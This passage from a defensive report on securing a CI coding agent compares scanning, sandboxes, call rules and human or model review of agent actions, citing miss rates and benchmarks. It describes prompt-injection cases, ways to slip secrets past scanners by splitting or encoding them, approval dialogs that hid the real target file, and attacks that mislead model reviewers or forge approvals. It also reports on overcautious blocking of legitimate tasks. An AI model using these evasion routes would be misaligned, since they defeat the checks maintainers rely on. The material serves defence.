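Corelight then installed five servers from lists of exact hashes and turned off updates. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages always matched the original list. But frozen packages keep their old flaws. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have chosen that day. Maintainers who freeze a server therefore have to scan its packages regularly and replace the vulnerable ones.

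These scans usually look up each version in a database of registered flaws, so they miss flaws that nobody has registered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the developer of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, fixed a serious flaw in September without issuing an advisory or an identifier. Ordinary vulnerability scanners would therefore not warn people who still ran an old version.

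### Flaws in the code that agents write

Scanning is more useful for the code that an agent proposes than in most other places, because a sandbox does not protect against mistakes in that code. A mistake may do nothing while the agent works and cause damage only after the maintainers merge it and other people run the program. Limiting the agent's permissions doesn't help either, because the agent needs no unusual access to write a bad line of code.

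Static analysis finds many such mistakes by tracing values through a program. Suppose a workflow inserts the title of each new issue into a shell command. The analyser marks the title as input that strangers control and the shell command as a dangerous destination. If it finds a path between them with no step that makes the title safe, it reports the path, which a developer can follow line by line.

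Snowflake, a data company, had a flaw of this kind in a public repository in June 2026. Anyone could have run commands on its runner by opening an issue with a specially written title. ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* reports that GitHub's code scanning had analysed the final version of the code change and raised no alerts. Red Agent, an AI scanner from the security company Wiz, found the flaw five days after it went live. Snowflake fixed it and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

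Wiz sells Red Agent, and one success does not show that AI scanners are generally better than static analysis. Wiz also had to correct its first account, because a Snowflake engineer, not GitHub Copilot, had written the vulnerable lines. The case does show that a code change can pass a standard scan and still contain a well-known kind of flaw.

Flaws in code are also much more common than attacks, so a larger share of a scanner's alarms are correct. Help Net Security's *New 42Crunch plugin helps developers find and fix API vulnerabilities* (2026) repeats a 2025 finding by Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, that 45% of AI-generated code contained vulnerabilities of well-known types. Newer models may do better. At a 45% rate, a mediocre scanner that found 60% of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would be right in about 71% of its alarms, compared with 1%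 for the far more accurate injection detector in the earlier example.

### AI vulnerability scanners in 2026

Static analysis needs someone to write rules for each kind of flaw. A language model can also look for mistakes in a program's logic that no rule describes, but it can just as easily report mistakes that don't exist. Microsoft's scanner, codenamed MDASH, addresses this by having some agents look for flaws while others debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit what remains (InfoQ, 2026); a working exploit is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a model's report alone.

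Results for MDASH come from several tests:

| What MDASH examined | Result |
|---|---|
| An unreleased driver with 21 planted flaws | Found all 21, with no false alarms |
| Past flaws in the Windows log-file driver | Found 96% |
| Past flaws in the Windows networking driver | Found 100% |
| Six open-source projects | Thousands of raw findings, reduced to 99 checked reports |

The test with planted flaws has the advantage that the driver was not in the models' training data, whereas public descriptions of the past Windows flaws may have been. But it included only 21 flaws. If they were a random sample, finding all of them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 13%. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* adds that Microsoft did not publish general false-alarm rates or say how many candidate findings preceded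 the 16 flaws it registered and patched.

The last row comes from a pilot that GitHub and Microsoft ran with open-source maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the six projects would have received at least 20 times as many items to check without this reduction. The findings that did not become reports were not necessarily false alarms, since several raw findings may describe the same flaw.

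A scanner can also feed its results back to the agent that wrote the code. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira explains that the company's repair agent reruns the scanners and the project's tests after each fix. This check catches repairs that leave the original flaw in place or break something the tests cover. It is weaker against flaws the scanner cannot detect, because the agent stops when the scanner finds no more flaws.

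Oliveira says that customers using an earlier version of the tool fixed their backlog of alerts four times as fast as people did without it. This is the company's own figure, and it measures how fast alerts disappear. Oliveira suggests two better signs that a project is getting safer: it contains fewer high-risk flaws over time, and fewer new ones reach users.

### Secrets in outgoing text

Secret scanners are usually more precise than injection detectors because many credentials have a fixed form. A service may start all its tokens with the same few letters and give them the same length, so ordinary prose almost never matches. Passwords are harder to detect because they can be any string. Scanners may flag strings that look random, but these include harmless file hashes and test data.

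Unlike the developers of a general scanner, the maintainers of the triage repository know which secrets the agent could reach. They could add a separate step that searches each comment for the exact model key and common encodings of it before the comment is posted. This step should run outside the agent's sandbox because it needs a copy of the key. It would rarely raise a false alarm, but a steered agent could still evade it by splitting the key across two comments or encoding it in an unexpected way. GitHub's Copilot agent similarly published credentials in a form that its scanner did not recognise.

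Secret scanning is most useful against accidents, because a developer who commits a settings file containing a password has no reason to disguise it. A simple pattern can catch the password before the file becomes public. If the scan runs only after publication, the maintainers should revoke the credential, because someone may already have copied it.

### The access that scanners need

A scanner in a CI/CD workflow is another program on the runner that an attacker can take over. Techzine's *Checkmarx Jenkins plugin compromised in new supply chain attack* reports that in 2026 a criminal group published a tampered version of a plugin for Checkmarx's code scanner. Checkmarx told anyone who had installed it to replace every secret that the runner could reach. The same group had compromised two of the company's GitHub components in March. Pillar Security reports that Trivy, another widely used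 scanner, had its release pipeline compromised in the campaign in which Claude Code refused an injection.

Maintainers can reduce this risk by running the scanner in a separate job with read-only access to the code and no release credentials. The scanner sends its findings to a later job, which blocks the change if necessary. As with any other plugin, maintainers should also pin the scanner to a reviewed version and verify what they install.

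### What scans leave for investigators

Scan records are useful even when the scanner fails to stop an attack. If the triage workflow stores each issue's text, its scan score and the model's later tool calls, an investigator can find the first malicious issue and every run that read it. The records have to be stored where a hijacked agent can't change them.

Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of flagging each of an attacker's texts, the chance of at least one alarm in five attempts is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. One of the five may still succeed, and the maintainers may overlook the alarm among many false ones. But once they know an attack took place, they can search earlier alarms for the same account or similar wording.

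For plugins, the most useful record is a hash of the code that the agent actually installed. After Plugin4Shell, a list of pinned versions could not show whether a machine had received the attacker's code, because the agent reported the expected version either way. An independently computed hash of the installed files would have exposed the difference. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. Plugin4Shell is a clear example, because even a scanner that checks every prompt has no access to the code that Git delivers.

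## Review of actions and code by people and models

A scanner produces a score or a list of findings, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the agent may go ahead. On a developer platform, a reviewer can approve or refuse a command before the agent runs it, or read a code change before the maintainers merge it.

Suppose a maintainer runs the agent on her laptop and asks it to fix the fault in issue 1347. A comment on the issue leads the agent to upload her access token to a stranger's server. The agent then fixes the fault with a correct one-line change and opens a pull request. The upload left nothing in the repository, so even a perfect review of the change would not reveal the theft. Conversely, every command may be harmless (open a file, edit it, run the tests) while the edit adds a serious flaw.

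| | Approving an action | Reviewing a code change |
|---|---|---|
| When | During the task, before the command runs | After the task, before the merge |
| What the reviewer has to go on | A command, often with no description of its effects | The changed lines, which stay available for a second look |
| What a refusal can prevent | A leak, a deletion or an unwanted message | Harmful code reaching the project's users |
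| What remains unchecked | Flaws in the code | Everything else the agent did during the task |

### A survey of coding-agent users

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review their agents' code and actions. 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, but 64 of them (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

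Of the seven types of action in the survey, respondents were most careful about letting an agent read secrets or other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about access to the internet, outside APIs and connected tools, which 36% often approved that way. This is worrying because an attacker needs such a connection to get stolen data out.

Developers who inspected diffs (displays of the lines a change adds and removes) were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were less careful than the others; 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how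 long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

All of these findings are self-reported. People forget what they approved, and those who want to appear careful will understate their lapses. Approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can also be sensible, so the 61% figure measures habit rather than mistakes. The survey did not ask about allowlists, which let some actions run without a prompt. Its participants were volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. The result is good evidence that the two kinds of review can differ, but a poor estimate of how often they do among developers in general.

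### Approval rates and fatigue

Usage data don't depend on users' memory. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since attentive users would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and this contrast is more informative than the 97% figure.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

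The testers worked in a test environment and risked none of their own files, so the figure for developers at work may be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. The decline over a session is better evidence of fatigue, because the stakes were equally low throughout. However, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who did not.

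Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a harness should not treat it as a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than either approval of each action or review by a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

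Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to make a sound decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Because the sample includes only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often users approve actions without harm.

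### Dialogs that showed the wrong file

In July 2026, the security company Wiz published details of GhostApproval, a flaw in six coding assistants. A file in a project could be a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, several of the assistants followed the link but showed only the project file's harmless name in the approval dialog. A developer who approved the edit could therefore let the agent change the sensitive file without knowing it.

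The vendors disagreed about whether they were responsible for the flaw. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report and then stopped responding. Anthropic rejected it as outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and approved the prompt. In a later reply, which ThreatCluster reproduces from Wiz's report, Anthropic said that it had already added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's list of affected versions, which includes the later 2.1.42. In any case, a user who approves an edit has not agreed to change a file that the dialog does not mention.

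### How Codex and Claude Code let a model decide

Codex's Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode use a model instead of a person to answer many of these prompts. They differ in which actions they review and what they give the reviewing model.

Codex runs commands within its sandbox's limits without review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A separate reviewer agent considers requests to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address or edit a file outside the permitted folders, as well as calls to MCP tools that require approval. Auto-review changes who answers these requests but does not change the sandbox's limits.

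Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user's rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools. In this mode, Claude Code ignores very broad user rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

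| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A request to go beyond the sandbox or use a tool that needs approval | An action that no rule allows and that is not an edit inside the project |
| What the reviewing model receives | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action | User messages and tool calls |
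| What follows a refusal | The agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way |
| When refusals stop the agent | After three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of a turn | After three in a row or 20 in a session, when a person takes over |

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding.

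Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs because they may contain an attacker's text. If the agent reads a file containing an instruction to send a password to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the upload because the user did not ask for it. However, without tool outputs, the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether a search returned that ID or the agent made it up. A separate probe scans tool outputs for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds a likely one.

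Codex's reviewer has more context and can make its own read-only checks, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. A developer who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review checks the retry again and can still refuse it.

Cursor has a similar feature, also called Auto-review, whose classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent often finds another way, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all.

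According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, but the command for running Claude Code without a user interface still starts in manual mode. Maintainers who want auto mode for a triage agent on a runner therefore have to select it. Nobody is present to take over during the run, so repeated refusals end it.

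### False alarms and misses

The developers have published error rates for both reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | Overreaching actions from real sessions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
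| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Codex | Requests from OpenAI's own use of Codex | Not given | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic overreaching actions | Not given | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Not given | Missed 0.7% |

The 0.9% is the closest figure to a false-alarm rate for Codex, because Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved, though some of those approvals may have been mistakes. The 0.7% is the miss rate for attacks that run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The miss rate rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say the extra misses were mostly actions too minor to block.

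In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In manual mode, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

The second stage of Claude Code's classifier reduces the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the miss rate for real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. The test of real overreaching actions included only 52 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the second miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server.

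An independent stress test examined whether Claude Code's auto mode could tell an authorised target from a similar unauthorised one, for example when the user had mentioned only one of two similar resources. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions that did. This is a second-hand account of a deliberately difficult test on an older model, Sonnet 4.6, so the 81% figure, like the 17% figure, is not a general miss rate. The results suggest that auto mode works much better against obviously dangerous commands than against ordinary-looking ones with the wrong target.

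### Review before the merge

Human review of code also seems to loosen with repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last, and the people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut back most on comments.

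The agents may have written better code, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and could not rule this out. They found that pull requests had not become smaller, and that approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than closer reading.

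Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. A comment under a pull request is therefore weak evidence that a person has read it. Even a person who approves the code may not fully understand it. Half of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

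Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated reviewer that OpenAI runs on every internal pull request. They trained it to make comments that are worth a developer's time, which means maximising

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm),

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost. A comment that is probably right about a minor matter can have a negative value, because someone has to check it. OpenAI therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss some real faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a noisy tool. For a security check this is a significant concession. Giving the reviewer access to the whole repository and letting it run code helped with both problems, because a diff does not show how a change affects the rest of the program.

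The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages measure how useful the comments were but not what the reviewer missed. In a separate test on faults that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than in human code. One possible reason is that Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model and may share blind spots.

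Other automated reviewers appear less persuasive. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites studies in which developers accepted fewer than half of the suggestions from the tool CodeRabbit and, on agents' pull requests, adopted suggestions from AI far less often than those from people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) puts missed faults at the top of its list of challenges, which also includes wrong advice from tools that ignored relevant code or documentation outside the pull request. For instance, a reviewer that reads only the changed lines might approve a new function without noticing that older code passes it text from an untrusted source.

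An attacker may also be able to influence the review. OpenAI's reviewer accepts guidelines from AGENTS.md, so a pull request that edits this file could change the standard applied to its own code unless the reviewer uses the version on the main branch. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk because a team may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

### Whether fewer prompts make people safer

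OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that constant approval prompts lead people to switch protections off. There is good evidence that people do this. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with the word `python`. On this argument, a model that misses some dangerous actions is still an improvement if the alternative is no check at all.

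A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose that a share *b* of sessions runs without any review, people catch a share *h* of dangerous actions in the rest, and a model would catch a share *m* in all of them. If dangerous actions are equally common in every session, moving everyone to the model catches more when

*m* > (1 − *b*)*h*.

If 25% of sessions start without prompts, as in Anthropic's earlier figure, even perfect human reviewers would catch at most 75% overall. Auto mode caught more, 83%, in the test with 52 real actions, but the uncertainty in that test extends down to about 70%. If people catch only 13.6% of the actions they review, as the paid testers did, their overall rate falls to about 10%, far below auto mode's.

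Model review helps on average, but a developer who reads every command carefully may catch more than the model does. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a developer, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The calculated average benefit also depends on people who had turned prompts off accepting the model's review. Trębacz and colleagues report that most Codex Desktop use within OpenAI, measured in tokens, now goes through Auto-review, but they don't report how much of that use was previously in full access mode and how much was under careful manual approval.

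Anthropic reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

The main objection to having one model guard another is that the text that hijacks the agent may also mislead its reviewer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) describe this as a circular dependency in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They add that no model can recover intentions the user never expressed, which fits the errors about consent in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. The AI Now Institute's July attack on AI code reviewers, which Infosecurity Magazine reported,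 worked against Claude Code and Codex.

Adding a reviewer prevents fewer attacks if it tends to fail in the same cases as the agent. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex's full access mode and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Auto-review had caught 99.3% of cases in OpenAI's synthetic test. If it had missed only 0.7% of the otherwise successful attacks here, independently of the agent's failures, the success rate would have been about 0.13%. The same text may have misled both the agent and the reviewer, or some harmful browser actions may never have triggered a review.

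None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the success rate was only 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. A pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provides better evidence. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

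Hiding tool outputs from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, answers part of the objection, since an attacker can then reach the classifier only through the agent's calls. Misleading content can also fool people, as the GhostApproval dialogs showed. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers caught only six of those, so adding a tired person after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw three prompts a day instead of hundreds might do much better, but the experiment did not test that.

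The argument about fatigue hardly applies to the unattended triage agent, because no one is answering its prompts. The maintainers can decide whether to add a model's review to the agent's existing limits. They can reserve their own review for the pull requests it proposes and the log of commands it ran to produce them. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

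## Platform limits and application checks compared

The triage agent's maintainers can choose from permissions, a sandbox, rules on individual calls, scanning and review. To compare these controls, suppose the maintainers start from the original workflow, in which the agent has a shell, a write token and the model key, and add one control at a time:

- **Permissions:** the token can read code and write to issues, a broker holds the model key, and the main branch accepts only approved pull requests.
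- **Sandbox:** commands can write only in the project folder and connect only to GitHub and the model provider.
- **Call rules:** the agent can read the project, run the tests, and post one comment and a few labels on the issue that started the run.
- **Scanning:** software examines the issue, the proposed code and the outgoing comment.
- **Review:** a model approves risky actions during the run, and a person approves each pull request.

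In every case, the agent also proposes fixes, and a separate job opens them as pull requests. The "if" clause in each cell is the assumption behind the mark.

| Outcome | Permissions | Sandbox | Call rules | Scanning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen secret | Prevented if no other credential is on the runner. The agent has no key to steal. | Reduced if programs cannot bypass the proxy. Uploads to unlisted sites fail, but a comment can carry the key. | Prevented if the key never appears in the project folder or the test output. No allowed tool can read it elsewhere. | Reduced if the key appears in a form the scanner recognises. An altered key passes. | Reduced if the request shows what the agent will send. The reviewer can still misjudge it. |
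| Deleted data | Reduced if no stronger credential is on the runner. The token cannot delete code but can alter issues. | Reduced if the sandbox starts. It protects files outside the project folder but not data behind GitHub's API. | Prevented if the tests delete nothing. No other allowed tool can. | Reduced if an injection causes the deletion and the detector recognises it. The agent's own mistakes contain no injection. | Reduced if the request shows what the command will delete. |
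| Harmful code merged | Reduced if no other agent can approve the pull request. A person can still approve bad code. | Unaffected if nothing else checks the patch. Editing code is part of the task. | Reduced if the rules list every sensitive file. They cannot judge the code in the other files. | Reduced if the flaw is of a kind the scanner can find. | Reduced if the reviewer reads and understands the change. |
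| Spam posted | Unaffected if the agent posts its own comments. The token does not limit their number. | Unaffected if GitHub is on the allowlist, as the task requires. | Reduced if the attacker cannot start unlimited runs. Each run can post once. | Reduced if the spam contains familiar links or wording. | Reduced if comments count as risky actions. |
| Harmful instruction left for a later run | Reduced if workflows do not share a cache. The agent cannot change the main branch but can leave a comment. | Reduced if instruction files are read-only and runs share no folder. | Reduced if later agents treat the comment as untrusted. | Reduced if the scanner also examines saved files and memory. | Reduced if the instruction appears in a pull request. A reviewer would not see a poisoned cache. |

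These marks are judgements based on how the controls work, not measurements. Neither scanning nor review is certain to prevent an outcome, because either can miss a case. The three "unaffected" marks are all for permissions and the sandbox, which cannot distinguish a harmful comment or patch from the useful ones the task requires.

### What happens when the model is fooled

A platform limit caps the damage even when an attacker has fooled the model, whereas an application check can take meaning and intent into account but is sometimes wrong. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) shows why the two can look equally good in a test.

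Yin tested several defences on 30 malicious and 20 harmless scenarios. One defence, a gate, refused risky tool calls unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. Another added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to ignore commands in outside content. No attack succeeded against either, even when the attacker rewrote the text after each failure. With the gate, the model proposed the forbidden action in 53.3% of these adaptive attacks, and the gate refused it every time. With the added instruction, the model proposed the action in 36.7% of them but left out details the tool needed. The model also completed none of the 20 harmless tasks when given that instruction.

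The gate depended on a record that the attacker couldn't write, whereas the instruction's effect depended on how one model happened to respond. A keyword filter did much worse. Fixed attacks got past it 20% of the time, and the rate rose to 83.3% after seven rounds of rewriting.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a similar separation between a validator agent that approves actions and an executor agent that carries them out. Poisoned memory led the validator to forge an approval in every trial, and without further protection the executor carried out the action each time. Adding a token check and a policy check before execution prevented all unauthorised actions, although the validator was still compromised in every trial.

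A limit can also be written wrongly, and software will enforce it as written. When Yin tested the gate together with a check on arguments in AgentDojo's banking tasks, three attacks succeeded, all by changing a password. The rule compared recipients with an approved list, so it didn't cover password changes, which have no recipient. Yin also found that the rule looked for a field named `recipient`, while the email tool's field was named `recipients`, so the rule never checked an email, and nothing in the agent's ordinary behaviour would have revealed the mistake.

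In one of the banking tasks, the user's new landlord has the same account number as the attacker. If the approved list includes that number, injected payments to it go through, but if the list omits it, the user cannot pay the rent. A reviewer that reads the user's request could distinguish the two payments by their purpose.

A check on text can still miss harm that occurs through tools. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge agents' written answers to 600 adversarial tasks, then ran matching tasks with working tools in a sandbox. Of the 347 cases in which the sandbox recorded harm, 291 had passed the check on the written answer. Only 1,834 of the 12,000 answers failed that check, which implies that the sandbox recorded harm in about 3% of cases whether the answer had passed or failed. The text and tool runs used separate model calls, so the result does not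 measure how well a scanner would work if it inspected the actual tool call. It does suggest that maintainers should not choose an agent by its written refusals alone.

### A worked example of expected loss

The maintainers can combine the frequency and severity of attacks in one estimate:

expected loss = exposures × success rate × damage per success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 malicious issues reach the agent each year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $10,000. The maintainers should then expect four successful attacks and $40,000 in losses a year.

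| Added control | Factor it changes | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 × 2% × $10,000 | $40,000 |
| A detector that stops half the malicious issues | Exposures | 100 × 2% × $10,000 | $20,000 |
| A model that resists injection better | Success rate | 200 × 0.5% × $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A reviewer that stops 80% of harmful actions | Success rate | 200 × 0.4% × $10,000 | $8,000 |
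| A sandbox that closes the worst ways out | Damage | 200 × 2% × $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Call rules that allow one comment and no shell | Damage | 200 × 2% × $1,000 | $4,000 |
| A broker and a narrower token | Damage | 200 × 2% × $500 | $2,000 |

The ranking of the controls depends on the invented inputs. However, an attacker can increase the number of attempts and the success rate, but cannot raise the damage per success above what the broker and the narrower token allow. Suppose the attacker opens ten times as many issues and learns to get past the detector and the reviewer. The expected loss rises to $400,000 (2,000 × 2% × $10,000) if those are the only two controls, but to $20,000 if the only controls are the broker and the narrower token.

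That holds only while the limits work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the maintainers left another usable key on the runner, and that every successful attack can use it if it is there. The expected loss with the broker is then 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $40,000 = $5,800. Searching the runner for stray credentials may therefore be worth more than buying a better detector.

Combining the detector, the reviewer and the broker gives 100 × 0.4% × $500, or $200. This assumes the detector and the reviewer fail independently, although the same text may fool both. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the controls. A rule that stops the agent from doing $50,000 worth of useful work a year would cost more than the $40,000 in losses from attacks it could prevent.

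### Studies that test layers on the same tasks

Few studies compare different kinds of control on the same tasks. Yin's is one of the clearest because it reports both attacks and useful work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, each defence faced 576 combinations of a user's task and an attack:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Added instructions in the prompt | 1.9% | 87.7% |
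| Confirmation gate and checks on arguments | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits the tools for each task | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The gate stopped most attacks but moderately reduced the agent's useful work, while the tool filter stopped all attacks but left the agent unable to do most of its job. The difference between the gate and the added instructions could be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.056). Yin found 11 attacks that AgentDojo's automatic checks had missed, so the true attack success rates are probably somewhat higher.

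The gate gave no significant improvement in AgentDojo's travel, workspace and Slack tasks. A fixed list of approved recipients works for a bank customer who pays the same few accounts, but legitimate recipients change more often in office work. A triage agent is closer to the bank customer, because it has to change only the issue that started the run. Yin, the preprint's sole author, designed both the gate and the taxonomy that favours it.

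*LivePI* (2026) combined a pattern-based scan of the prompt with a policy on tool calls. Across 169 attacks on an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.3-Codex, this reduced the success rate from 27.2% to 0%. In 123 separate ordinary tasks, the policy sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one. The combination seems to add little burden, but the researchers had written seven of the policy's rules to protect the resources under attack, and they did not report how much each layer contributed. Interruptions were also rare partly because those rules covered few of the ordinary tools.

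*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit from limits. It tested versions of CaMeL and Progent, adapted for agents with a shell, on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task per test. Neither system clearly reduced attack success, while a model trained to resist injection did. One possible reason is that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so rules about tools do little to separate safe actions from harmful ones. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, so other versions of CaMeL or Progent might still work.

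In one setup tested in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), 95% of attacks through an MCP tool succeeded, but the model refused every attack once the harness labelled the content as a malicious prompt. However, the researchers had chosen a model and attack whose combined results varied widely between agents, and a harness would first have to identify which content to label.

The study of validators and executors found that limits do little to stop a misled agent from refusing too much. When a fabricated approval made the validator suspicious, it wrongly blocked 59.3% of legitimate tasks without the added checks and 49.1% with them. The checks could block an action but could not make the validator approve one. *SafeHarness* (2026) usefully measures the share of attacked tasks that the agent completes safely, so an agent cannot score well by not responding. Its benchmark also marks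 which tasks an agent should refuse, which helps the grading model tell correct refusals from overcautious ones.

Li and colleagues measured time as well as attacks and completed tasks, but they compared competing call rules with one another. No published study seems to test permissions, a sandbox, call rules, scanning and review on the same tasks and report attack success, useful work, delay and cost for each. A maintainer therefore has to piece together a comparison from tests that used different models, attacks and tasks.

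### Three positions on what to rely on

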